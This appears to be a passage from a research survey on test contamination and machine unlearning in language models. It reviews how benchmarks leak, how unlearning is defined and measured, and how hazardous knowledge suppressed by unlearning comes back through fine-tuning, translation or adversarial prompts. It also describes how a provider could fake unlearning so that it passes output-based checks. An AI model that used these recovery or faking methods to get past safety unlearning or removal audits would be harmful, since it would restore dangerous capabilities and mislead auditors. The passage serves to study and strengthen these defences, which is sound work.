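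### Freshly written tests

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the test questions, but they can write new questions like the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K. Human writers produced them without help from language models, and the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

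Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Their training data may have been cleaner, but the researchers thought it more likely that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. A model that would score 95% on a clean test also cannot gain more than 5 points from contamination. Even models with large drops kept most of their ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

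Inflation is the difference between the scores of a contaminated model and an uncontaminated one on the same questions. A fresh test instead compares one model's scores on two sets of questions, so any difference in difficulty between the sets adds to the measured inflation or hides some of it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their two sets are very similar but not identically distributed. A model's score can also drop on the fresh questions without any leak if its developer tuned it to the style of the benchmark.

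More recent comparisons involve programming agents. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark that uses private code to reduce the risk of contamination. It has replaced SWE-bench Pro in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. In tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. These drops of 13 and 16 points suggest that the models had adapted to the familiar tasks. But the changed tasks may also be harder, and there are no results from a model that could not have seen the originals to show how much of the drop this explains.

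### Paraphrases and near-copies

Inflation is harder to define when the training data contains a question's content but not its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found semantic duplicates for every MBPP task and 76% of CodeForces problems. All the standard filters together caught only 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

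Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the paraphrased half and the other half. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely raised accuracy. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed four paraphrases of each question in one half into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the paraphrases, although part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without them got worse.

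These results show that the usual experimental design can miss inflated scores. Magar and Schwartz, like Bordt and colleagues, measured contamination as the difference between one model's scores on seen and unseen questions. By that measure, the MuSR paraphrases caused no inflation, because scores rose equally on the seen and unseen halves. But the model scored about 20 points higher than one that never trained on the paraphrases.

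Researchers disagree about whether to subtract such a gain. Wei and colleagues treat improvement on unseen questions as generalization that needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" if it does not extend to related benchmarks, and argue that it makes scores misleading as a measure of general reasoning. Their evidence is mixed. The MuSR gains did not carry over to a set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles throughout, so they were unlikely to show an improvement. Training on paraphrased MBPP tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model got better at programming more generally.

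Training on paraphrased test questions does not always raise the score. In *Hubble*, models pretrained on reworded MMLU questions did no better on the originals. *Hubble* mixed the reworded questions into ordinary pretraining text, while Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on detailed solutions, which may have taught it a method for solving the problems.

One of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard programming exercise. A developer could remove an exact copy of the test question from the training data and leave the model's knowledge of programming almost unchanged. But removing every example that teaches the same technique would also remove some of that knowledge, so the drop in score would no longer measure only the effect of having seen the test.

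## What would it mean for a model to have unlearned something?

It is easy to remove a text from the training data before training, but hard to remove its effect on the model afterwards. Suppose Ilse Brandt asks a company to delete her dentist's letter, which it has already used to train a chatbot. The company also wants the chatbot to lose any knowledge that would help someone make a virus more dangerous. Researchers call both tasks unlearning, but they require different changes to the model.

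Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for the two goals. *Untraining* removes the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes a whole body of knowledge or a behaviour, and the forget set only gives examples of what to remove. In Brandt's case, which calls for untraining, the forget set is one letter, and the model may keep everything it learned from other texts. For unlearning, the forget set might be a few hundred papers on a subject, and the model should also lose what it learned about that subject from texts outside the set.

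### The retrained model as a standard

Research on unlearning grew out of requests like Brandt's. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as datasets, although this is still debated. Destroying a model over one letter would be extreme. Training a new one without the letter would completely remove the letter's influence, but a company might have to retrain for thousands of such requests.

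A cheaper method would adjust the existing model until nobody could tell it from a retrained one. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the dataset, *F* the forget set and *U* the unlearning method. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *F*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *R*] + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here *A*(*D* ∖ *F*) is the retrained model, which varies from run to run.

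*R* might be the set of models that give Brandt's number a probability above one in a million. If 10% of retrained models belong to *R*, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between 9.0% and 11.1% of unlearned models must belong to it too. As in differential privacy, ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities of belonging to *R*, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

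A model trained with differential privacy already meets this standard for a single record, so a company that had trained its chatbot this way could meet Brandt's request without changing the model. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. If training had an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the standard bound for ten records is an ε of 10, which lets the probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 22,000.

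The standard applies to a method, and inspecting one finished model cannot show whether the method meets it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights. Weights close to those of a retrained model therefore do not prove deletion, and the paper concludes that a model's owner must provide evidence that they carried out a valid procedure.

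### Why an untrained model may still answer

Untraining should remove only what counterfactual memorization measures, so the model should keep whatever it could do without the example. In the earlier table of invented accuracies, perfect untraining would sharply lower accuracy on the personal letter, but accuracy on notice A would stay at 0.76 because notice B is nearly identical. A tester who expected the model to fail on notice A would wrongly conclude that untraining had not worked.

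If the model barely memorized the forget set, and the forget set had little influence on other examples, unlearning should leave the model almost unchanged. If the model memorized the forget set but its performance on other examples did not depend on that set, only performance on the forget set should drop. If performance on other examples did depend on the forget set, the model should get worse at those too, even if the developer would rather keep that ability.

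Correct untraining lowers the probability that the model outputs Brandt's telephone number to that of a random guess. If a tennis club newsletter in the training data also prints her number but is not in the forget set, the model may still output it. Bogen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user supplies a person's address and other details, and the model infers something about that person's health from the records of similar people. Deleting the person's own records would not prevent this.

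Forcing an answer out of the model can move it further from the standard. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, prove a simple bound. Let ρ be the probability that the retrained model would give to a set of answers, and suppose an unlearning method pushes that probability down to α or less. The two models then differ by at least

ρ − α

in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Suppose that the forget set contains news reports of a minister's resignation in May, and that other reports remain in the data. If a retrained model would answer "May" 70% of the time and the unlearned model does so 5% of the time, they are at least 65 percentage points apart. Suppressing only one wording avoids some of this damage but leaves paraphrases available.

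Cong and colleagues therefore try to estimate how much the forget set raised the probability of each answer and subtract only that. They train two small assistant models, one on the forget set and similar retained examples, and the other on those retained examples alone. As the main model generates text, they subtract the first assistant's score for each possible next token from the main model's score and add the second's. The method aims to make the main model behave like one retrained without the forget set, but it leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

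### Why a body of knowledge is harder to define

Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a similar standard for the second aim. Let *F*ᶠᵘˡˡ be the set of all training examples that convey the unwanted knowledge. The unlearning method receives only a sample of these, *F*, but the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from *A*(*D* ∖ *F*ᶠᵘˡˡ), a model trained without any of the examples in *F*ᶠᵘˡˡ.

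Nobody can list *F*ᶠᵘˡˡ for dangerous biology. It would include papers, textbook chapters, forum posts and translations, and the sample does not show where the subject ends. Fifty papers on how influenza spreads could represent one kind of experiment, influenza research or all of virology. With large language models, researchers often do not know which training texts produced an ability, and their forget set may not even have been in the training data.

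Harmless texts can also convey dangerous knowledge when combined. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry. Removing only the explicitly dangerous texts wouldn't prevent this, and removing all of high-school chemistry would make the model much less useful. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there may be no natural set of examples to remove, so their definition doesn't apply.

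The choice of aim affects which methods work. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Goel and colleagues on removing the effects of corrupted training data. Methods designed for untraining failed badly when the researchers had identified only some of the corrupted examples. Such methods can succeed at untraining and still leave most of the unwanted behaviour in place.

Other researchers have tried to avoid listing examples by describing the unwanted material statistically. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) starts from one probability distribution to forget, *p*₁, and another to keep, *p*₂. The edited data, with distribution *p*, must satisfy

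KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*) ≥ α and KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*) ≤ ε,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second distribution describes data from the first. The edited data should describe the unwanted material badly and the rest well. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace these two conditions with a hypothesis test that compares the edited data with each distribution. Both proposals can show that removing a well-chosen part of the unwanted data is enough by their criteria. But someone still has to decide what belongs to *p*₁, and the criteria apply to the data, so they do not directly establish what a model trained on it will know.

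### What training throws away

Even untraining a precisely specified forget set may be impossible without the rest of the data. Many methods for language models use only the trained model and the forget set, because revisiting the retained data takes a lot of computation. The simplest is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no method limited to these two inputs can always succeed.

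Their argument needs only a very simple learner. A clinic, for example, might classify patients as ill if a blood reading is above a threshold. The learner places the threshold halfway between the highest reading from a healthy patient and the lowest from an ill one. The table adapts one of their constructions to this example.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient's reading | 0 | 0 |
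| Ill patients' readings | 1 and 1 | 1 and 20 |
| Threshold after training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold after retraining without one ill patient whose reading was 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

An ill patient with a reading of 1 asks the clinic to delete her record. The unlearning method receives the same threshold, 0.5, and the same record for both datasets, so it must behave the same way, but the right answer is 0.5 for the first dataset and 10 for the second. Choosing at random between the two would be wrong half the time. The right answer depends on the other ill patient's reading, which had no effect on the original threshold, so the trained model contains no information about it.

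The proof extends this to *k* datasets that give the same model but have widely separated retrained versions. The unlearning method has the same output distribution for all of them, so it gives at least one correct answer a probability of at most 1/*k*, although retraining would produce that answer almost every time. ε must therefore be at least about ln *k*. The theorem also requires that the method barely change a model when there is nothing to delete. Otherwise, a method that replaced every model with the same useless one would meet the standard perfectly. For support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, the retrained versions can be arbitrarily far apart, so no useful forget-only method can guarantee any finite ε for all datasets, even for a single deleted example.

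A learner could escape this result by storing its whole dataset inside the model. Radić and colleagues therefore calculate how much a model has to store. Let *M* be the trained model, let *F*₁ to *F*ₖ be possible deletion requests, and let *Wᵢ* be the model that retraining would produce after request *Fᵢ*. Then

*I*(*M*; *D*) ≥ Σᵢ *H*(*Wᵢ* | *W*₁, …, *Wᵢ*₋₁, *F*₁, …, *Fᵢ*) − penalty.

The left side is the mutual information between the model and its dataset, the number of bits the model contains about its training data. Each term in the sum is the remaining uncertainty about one retrained model, given the requests so far and the earlier retrained models. The model must therefore contain all the new information its possible retrained versions would reveal, with any overlap counted once. The penalty grows as the unlearning guarantee gets looser.

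Suppose a learner is trained on *n* readings from *N* possible values and returns the lowest positive one. In the distribution of datasets that the proof uses, the ordinary model contains log₂(*N*/*n*) bits about its data, which is 10 bits for 1,000 readings from 1,024,000 possible values. If patients may withdraw, the model must also store the second-lowest positive reading in case the lowest is deleted, the third in case both are, and so on. Supporting near-exact deletion of up to *m* readings, where *m* is at most half of *n*, takes about *m* × log₂(*N*/*n*) bits, or 1,000 bits for 100 deletions. In an example with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line, the ordinary model is identical for every dataset and so contains no information about its data, but supporting the deletion of even one record requires storage proportional to the number of records.

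Brown and colleagues showed that accuracy can require memorization, and this result implies that deletion can too. A model built for forget-only deletion may have to store more information about its training data than an ordinary model does, whereas most people who ask for deletion want it to store less.

An unlearning method can use information stored outside the model. Under the formal standard above, and in the more recent *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the method has access to the full dataset. According to *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023), many provable methods store checkpoints from training, detailed statistics, or many models trained on separate parts of the data. At the very least, they keep the data that remains after deletion. Some of these methods work only if the developer planned for deletion before training, so they do not work on models already trained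 in the usual way.

### From thresholds to language models

Radić and colleagues leave open how far their bounds apply to large networks. Their impossibility result covers only the worst case, and a method that fails on specially built datasets might work on most real ones. A network's weights also contain far more information than a single threshold does, and some of what the network has memorized might help with later deletions. But a large language model's capacity is far too small to hold a copy of its dataset.

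*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, by Yu, He and colleagues (2025), provides the most direct evidence on language models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instruction following, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, then used gradient ascent and two related methods to remove it. Without that stage, the other three are the same and in the same order, so all four versions of a model should match the same retrained model.

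They diverged within a few steps. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the refusal stage occurred. Unlearning was usually slowest when that stage came last. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it learned them last.

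Yu and colleagues also prove that, for linear models trained in two stages, gradient ascent makes the predictions of models trained in different orders diverge exponentially. They conclude that a method cannot match retraining if it uses only the forget set and ignores the order of training. For language models, the evidence for this comes from experiments with three similar methods, so a better method that uses only the forget set may exist. The experiments still show that commonly used methods do not reliably reproduce a retrained model.

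### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that most of what is called unlearning in language models should be called something else. They would reserve the term for methods that start with a precisely specified forget set and aim to match a model retrained without it. They would give other names to training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling its internal representations or replacing one fact with another. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse: they call matching the retrained model "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole subject or behaviour.

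Yoon and colleagues object that using "unlearning" loosely rewards the wrong result. WMDP, a common benchmark, counts lower accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as success. They class this as suppressing a capability, because the benchmark involves no defined forget set and no retrained model. In another example, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions copied from a competitor without permission. The model could later refuse to repeat the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. It has not unlearned the data if a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement.

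Others reply that most people care about what a model outputs. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often enough when the goal is only to stop disclosure, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that many parties really want suppression. In a legal parallel, the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google could comply with a request by hiding links in its search results for EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Suppression may even protect Brandt better than untraining would, since it can also cover the copy of her number in the tennis club's newsletter.

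Suppression is not enough if Brandt objects that the company used her letter without consent, or if the law requires removal. A filter that blocks her number also needs some record of the number to recognize it. And if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

For dangerous biology, neither approach is enough alone. A user can include facts in the prompt that were absent from the training data, and a capable model may be able to reason from them. Bogen and colleagues also note that a harmless answer about a single chemical reaction could supply the one step a user was missing.

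## How can one test whether unlearned knowledge is gone?

A model that stops answering questions about dangerous viruses may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it in its weights without producing it. Researchers call the first outcome removal and the second suppression. The difference matters most for openly released models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and may bring suppressed knowledge back.

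Most unlearning methods for language models adjust the weights of a finished model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) groups them by what they try to change. Some methods, such as gradient ascent, make the forget set's text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this too, but uses a reference model to limit how far the weights move. Other methods push the model's predictions towards a chosen distribution, such as one that gives every token the same probability. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers a network's internal layers compute as it processes a text. It pushes the activations for forget-set texts towards a random direction and tries to leave those for other texts unchanged.

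A model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied an unlearning method based on gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B, and the model's accuracy on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology fell from 71% to 3%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would get about 25% right. The model scored lower than that because it had mostly stopped giving usable answers, and when it did answer, it was right 59% of the time. Translating the questions into Hindi raised its accuracy to 37%. Fine-tuning it on ordinary web text raised its accuracy to 73%, slightly above the original score. That text was not about biology, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

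Extraction tests can also suggest that unlearning has worked while the model still has the knowledge. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved models' weights in small steps from their original values to their unlearned ones. The models first stopped reproducing the forget set word for word, and only later got worse at answering questions about its content.

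### Recovering facts by training on other facts

One test is to retrain the unlearned model on the forgotten material and see whether the knowledge returns, but retraining can also teach the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

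They define removal by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had fully unlearned the date should have ended up with weights that were not predictably different. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where θ is the model's weights after training, *U* is the unlearning method, *Y* is the answer to the question and *I* is mutual information. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test looks for information that further training can bring out:

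1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the remaining group.

The questions used for fine-tuning must be independent of the questions used for testing. If two questions depend on the same information, training on one teaches the answer to the other, so even a model that had lost the knowledge would seem to recover it. Deeb and Roger therefore had to filter WMDP, which contains overlapping questions. When the facts are independent, fine-tuning can teach the model the format of the questions and undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the model the facts being tested.

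They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on false answers. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining group after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered performance on other tasks by no more than 5%. Most of the forgotten dates were still recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on the material the model was supposed to keep.

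Guessing inflates these percentages a little. Suppose the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. A model with no knowledge would get 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model gets about 53%, so it has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The results were different for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Many unlearning studies use invented facts because researchers can be sure no other text contains them, so those studies may make removal look easier than it is. But this comparison involved only one set of fine-tuned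 facts.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a low rate does not prove that it is gone. A method might hide each fact differently, in which case training on some facts would not reveal the others. To make the test harder, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and changed only the second half to hide selected ones. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays still raised accuracy on others from 35% to 83%. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). Because it requires independent facts, it cannot test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

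### How quickly would a model learn it for the first time?

When independent facts are not available, a tester can measure how quickly the model relearns the forgotten material itself. The number of training steps means little without a comparison to a model that never saw the material, because that model would learn something from it too.

*UnAct* (2026) makes such a comparison for image classifiers. The researchers unlearned one class of images with their own method and with selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights most important to the forgotten images. They then trained both unlearned models, and a model retrained without the class, on a few forgotten images at a time, mixed with other images. After five steps, accuracy on the forgotten class was 87.3% for their own method, 33.6% for SSD and 0.0% for the retrained model. Both unlearned models had therefore kept information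 that helped them relearn the class.

Running a test on the retrained model can also reveal that the test is faulty. When each training step included only one forgotten image, the training damaged the retrained model, lowering its accuracy on the other classes to below 41%, and in one case to 4.4%. The researchers drew no conclusion from that version of the test.

Two models can give the same outputs and still relearn at different speeds. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) started with a model that had never seen the unwanted data and trained two others to copy its outputs. One had previously trained on the unwanted data, while the other started from random weights. Both learned to copy the outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained all three on the unwanted data, the one that had started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the model it copied,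 but the one with previous exposure learned it faster.

Slow relearning can also mislead, since some methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected in this way and recovered its knowledge after trying many more learning rates and lengths of training. A tester who tries only one setting may conclude that the knowledge is gone when the learning rate was badly chosen.

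### Forty-five matched comparisons

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built the missing comparison for small language models. They used nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, they trained the model on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They also trained a matched reference model on the same sequence without the four facts to forget. They then applied several unlearning methods at various strengths, producing 820 unlearned models to compare with the reference models.

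Retrained models also vary from run to run. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, 90% of the differences in loss on individual facts were below 0.93 for the typical model family and below 2.92 for the noisiest. It makes no sense to require an unlearned model to match one retrained model more closely than two retrained models match each other.

A common test measures how closely the unlearned model's predictions match the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that leftover knowledge can improve a model's score on this test. Models with adequate scores had an average loss on reworded versions of the forgotten facts that was 2.82 lower than the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. Unlearning had suppressed the familiar phrasings, but the models could still recognize the facts in other words.

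Some unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, train on particular phrasings of the facts to be removed. Between 77% and 87% of the models they produced still showed knowledge of those facts when the wording changed. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change caused by learning the facts, worked better across phrasings but damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was supposed to keep.

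### Certifying removal without a retrained model

Developers of large models rarely have a retrained version for comparison, so Yang and Yeung also looked for a test that works without one. They first set fixed limits on how much a model could lose of the knowledge it was meant to keep, and on how far its behaviour could differ from the original's after it relearned the forgotten facts. Only three of the 820 unlearned models passed, and only one of the 45 retrained models did. Even the original models, which had learned all the facts, failed the limit for retained knowledge in 41 cases. The limits were wrong, but without the retrained models, it would have looked as if every unlearning method had failed.

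A comparison with matched controls worked better. The tester rewords each forgotten fact and measures how much the unlearned model's loss on it differs from that of a base model that never learned the fact. The tester does the same for similar invented facts that neither model has seen, and rejects the unlearned model if its loss relative to the base model is significantly lower on the forgotten facts. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44.

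As with the conformal test, too few controls make it impossible to reject anything. With four forgotten facts and four controls, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight facts rank as the easiest, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/70. A tester who compares 20 unlearned models at an overall false-positive rate of 5% needs a *p*-value of 1/400 or lower to reject even one. With 16 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/4,845, which is low enough.

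Passing this test shows only that the test detected no leftover knowledge. To see whether a developer could cheat the test, Yang and Yeung left the original model's knowledge intact and lowered the score of each forbidden answer by a fixed amount before the model chose its output. The altered model passed the comparison with controls in 28 of the 45 cases and a fuller set of output-based tests in 12. A relearning test would detect this kind of cheating, because such a model regains the answers almost immediately. Yang and Yeung therefore offer their test for ordinary unlearning methods, not for developers who try to cheat.

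They also prove a more basic limit on testing without a retrained model. The tester must then estimate how well a retrained model would have known the forgotten facts, and never-learned facts provide that estimate only if nothing in the retained data helps the model infer the forgotten ones. TOFU, a common benchmark of questions about invented authors, violates this condition. A model retrained without some of those authors still had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on their answers, because the style of the other answers made them predictable. Its loss on the comparison questions was about 8. The test rejected every unlearned model, and it would have rejected a perfectly unlearned one too.

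With limits based on the retrained models and the noise between them, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of those 38 models, 29 came from the family with the noisiest retraining, where the test was most lenient. Only four models passed when the strictest family's limit was applied to all families. The experiments used small models and only four facts to forget at a time. All of these facts were taught by further training, so Deeb and Roger's warning about invented facts applies here too.

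### Checking for changes inside the model

Output tests depend on answers that the model's provider controls. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows how a dishonest provider could exploit this with an image classifier. The provider can fake the removal of a whole class by changing only the final layer, and the removal of individual images by keeping a list of them and returning predictions like those for unseen images. These fakes passed three output tests, including one based on the membership attack LiRA, about 97% of the time.

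Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models. Their test measures how much unlearning changed the activations for the forgotten images, which other images the model represents as similar to them, and how typical the forgotten images now look. It also measures these things for similar images that the model was supposed to retain. The test accepts the claim of unlearning if the forgotten images changed significantly more than the retained ones on at least two of four measures. It was correct in 98.9% of cases for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of false claims. Without the retained images as controls, its accuracy in one experiment fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images, because ordinary updates also change activations.

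This is evidence that the provider carried out an unlearning procedure on the requested images, but not that the information is gone. When the provider removed only three-quarters of the requested images, the test accepted 84% of the class requests and 65% of the others. It also accepted about 98% of the classes unlearned with SSD, and the study counted these acceptances as correct. In *UnAct*, however, a model unlearned with SSD relearned the forgotten class much faster than a retrained model did. The two studies used different networks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

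The verifier needs access to the activations of both models and has to trust the software that reports them. Zhou and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models that generate text. For those models, a change in activations may be especially weak evidence that knowledge is gone, because RMU is designed to change activations but leaves most of the knowledge recoverable.

### Damage to related knowledge

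A model can also fail questions about dangerous viruses because unlearning has damaged its general knowledge of biology. Researchers usually check for such damage with MMLU, but few of its questions are close to the forgotten subject. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote 100 harmless expert-level questions on topics close to WMDP's hazardous biology, and another 100 for cybersecurity. They also tried to recover the hazardous answers with several kinds of adversarial prompt. The table gives accuracy for some of the models in the biology test.

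| Model | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, strongest attack | MMLU | Related harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B after RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B after SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr 7B after RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |

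RMU lowered Zephyr's score by only about one point on MMLU but by 51 points on the related harmless questions. In Llama, RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, looked equally successful when the researchers asked the hazardous questions directly, but an adversarial prompt recovered most of the answers after SimNPO and almost none after RMU. After RMU, however, Llama also scored close to guessing on the harmless questions, so it may simply have become unable to answer advanced biology questions. Resistance to prompts also does not show that knowledge is gone, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of it from Llama 3 8B after RMU by fine-tuning the model.

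GPT-5.2 wrote the harmless questions, and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 51-point drop is far too large to be chance. It is harder to say how much of the drop is a fault, because a model that had never read the hazardous texts might also know less about neighbouring topics, and Diamant and colleagues had no such model to test.

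### Models that never learned the subject

Developers can create that comparison by filtering a subject out of the data before pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They compiled a list of key terms from biology papers, and their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the late stage of training, a milder version passed these documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

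They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

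The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The comparison models used circuit breaking, which disrupts activations for harmful text much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid that protection but did not raise the filtered models' scores, because unrelated text can reveal suppressed knowledge but can't teach a model what it never learned.

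Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included an abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt. So a test of what the weights contain cannot show how much a model would help someone who already has the right documents.

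Filters also misclassify documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* directs what the model learns about the target subject into a designated set of weights that the developer can later remove. Those weights may also capture some of the knowledge from documents that the filter missed.

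### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a model could be made even harder to retrain than one that had never been trained on the data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from a collection of educational web pages. They then pretrained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. Every 50 steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the most medical documents they had removed.

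They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers was as low as that of a model pretrained without filtering. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Protection | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (1.03 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
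| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

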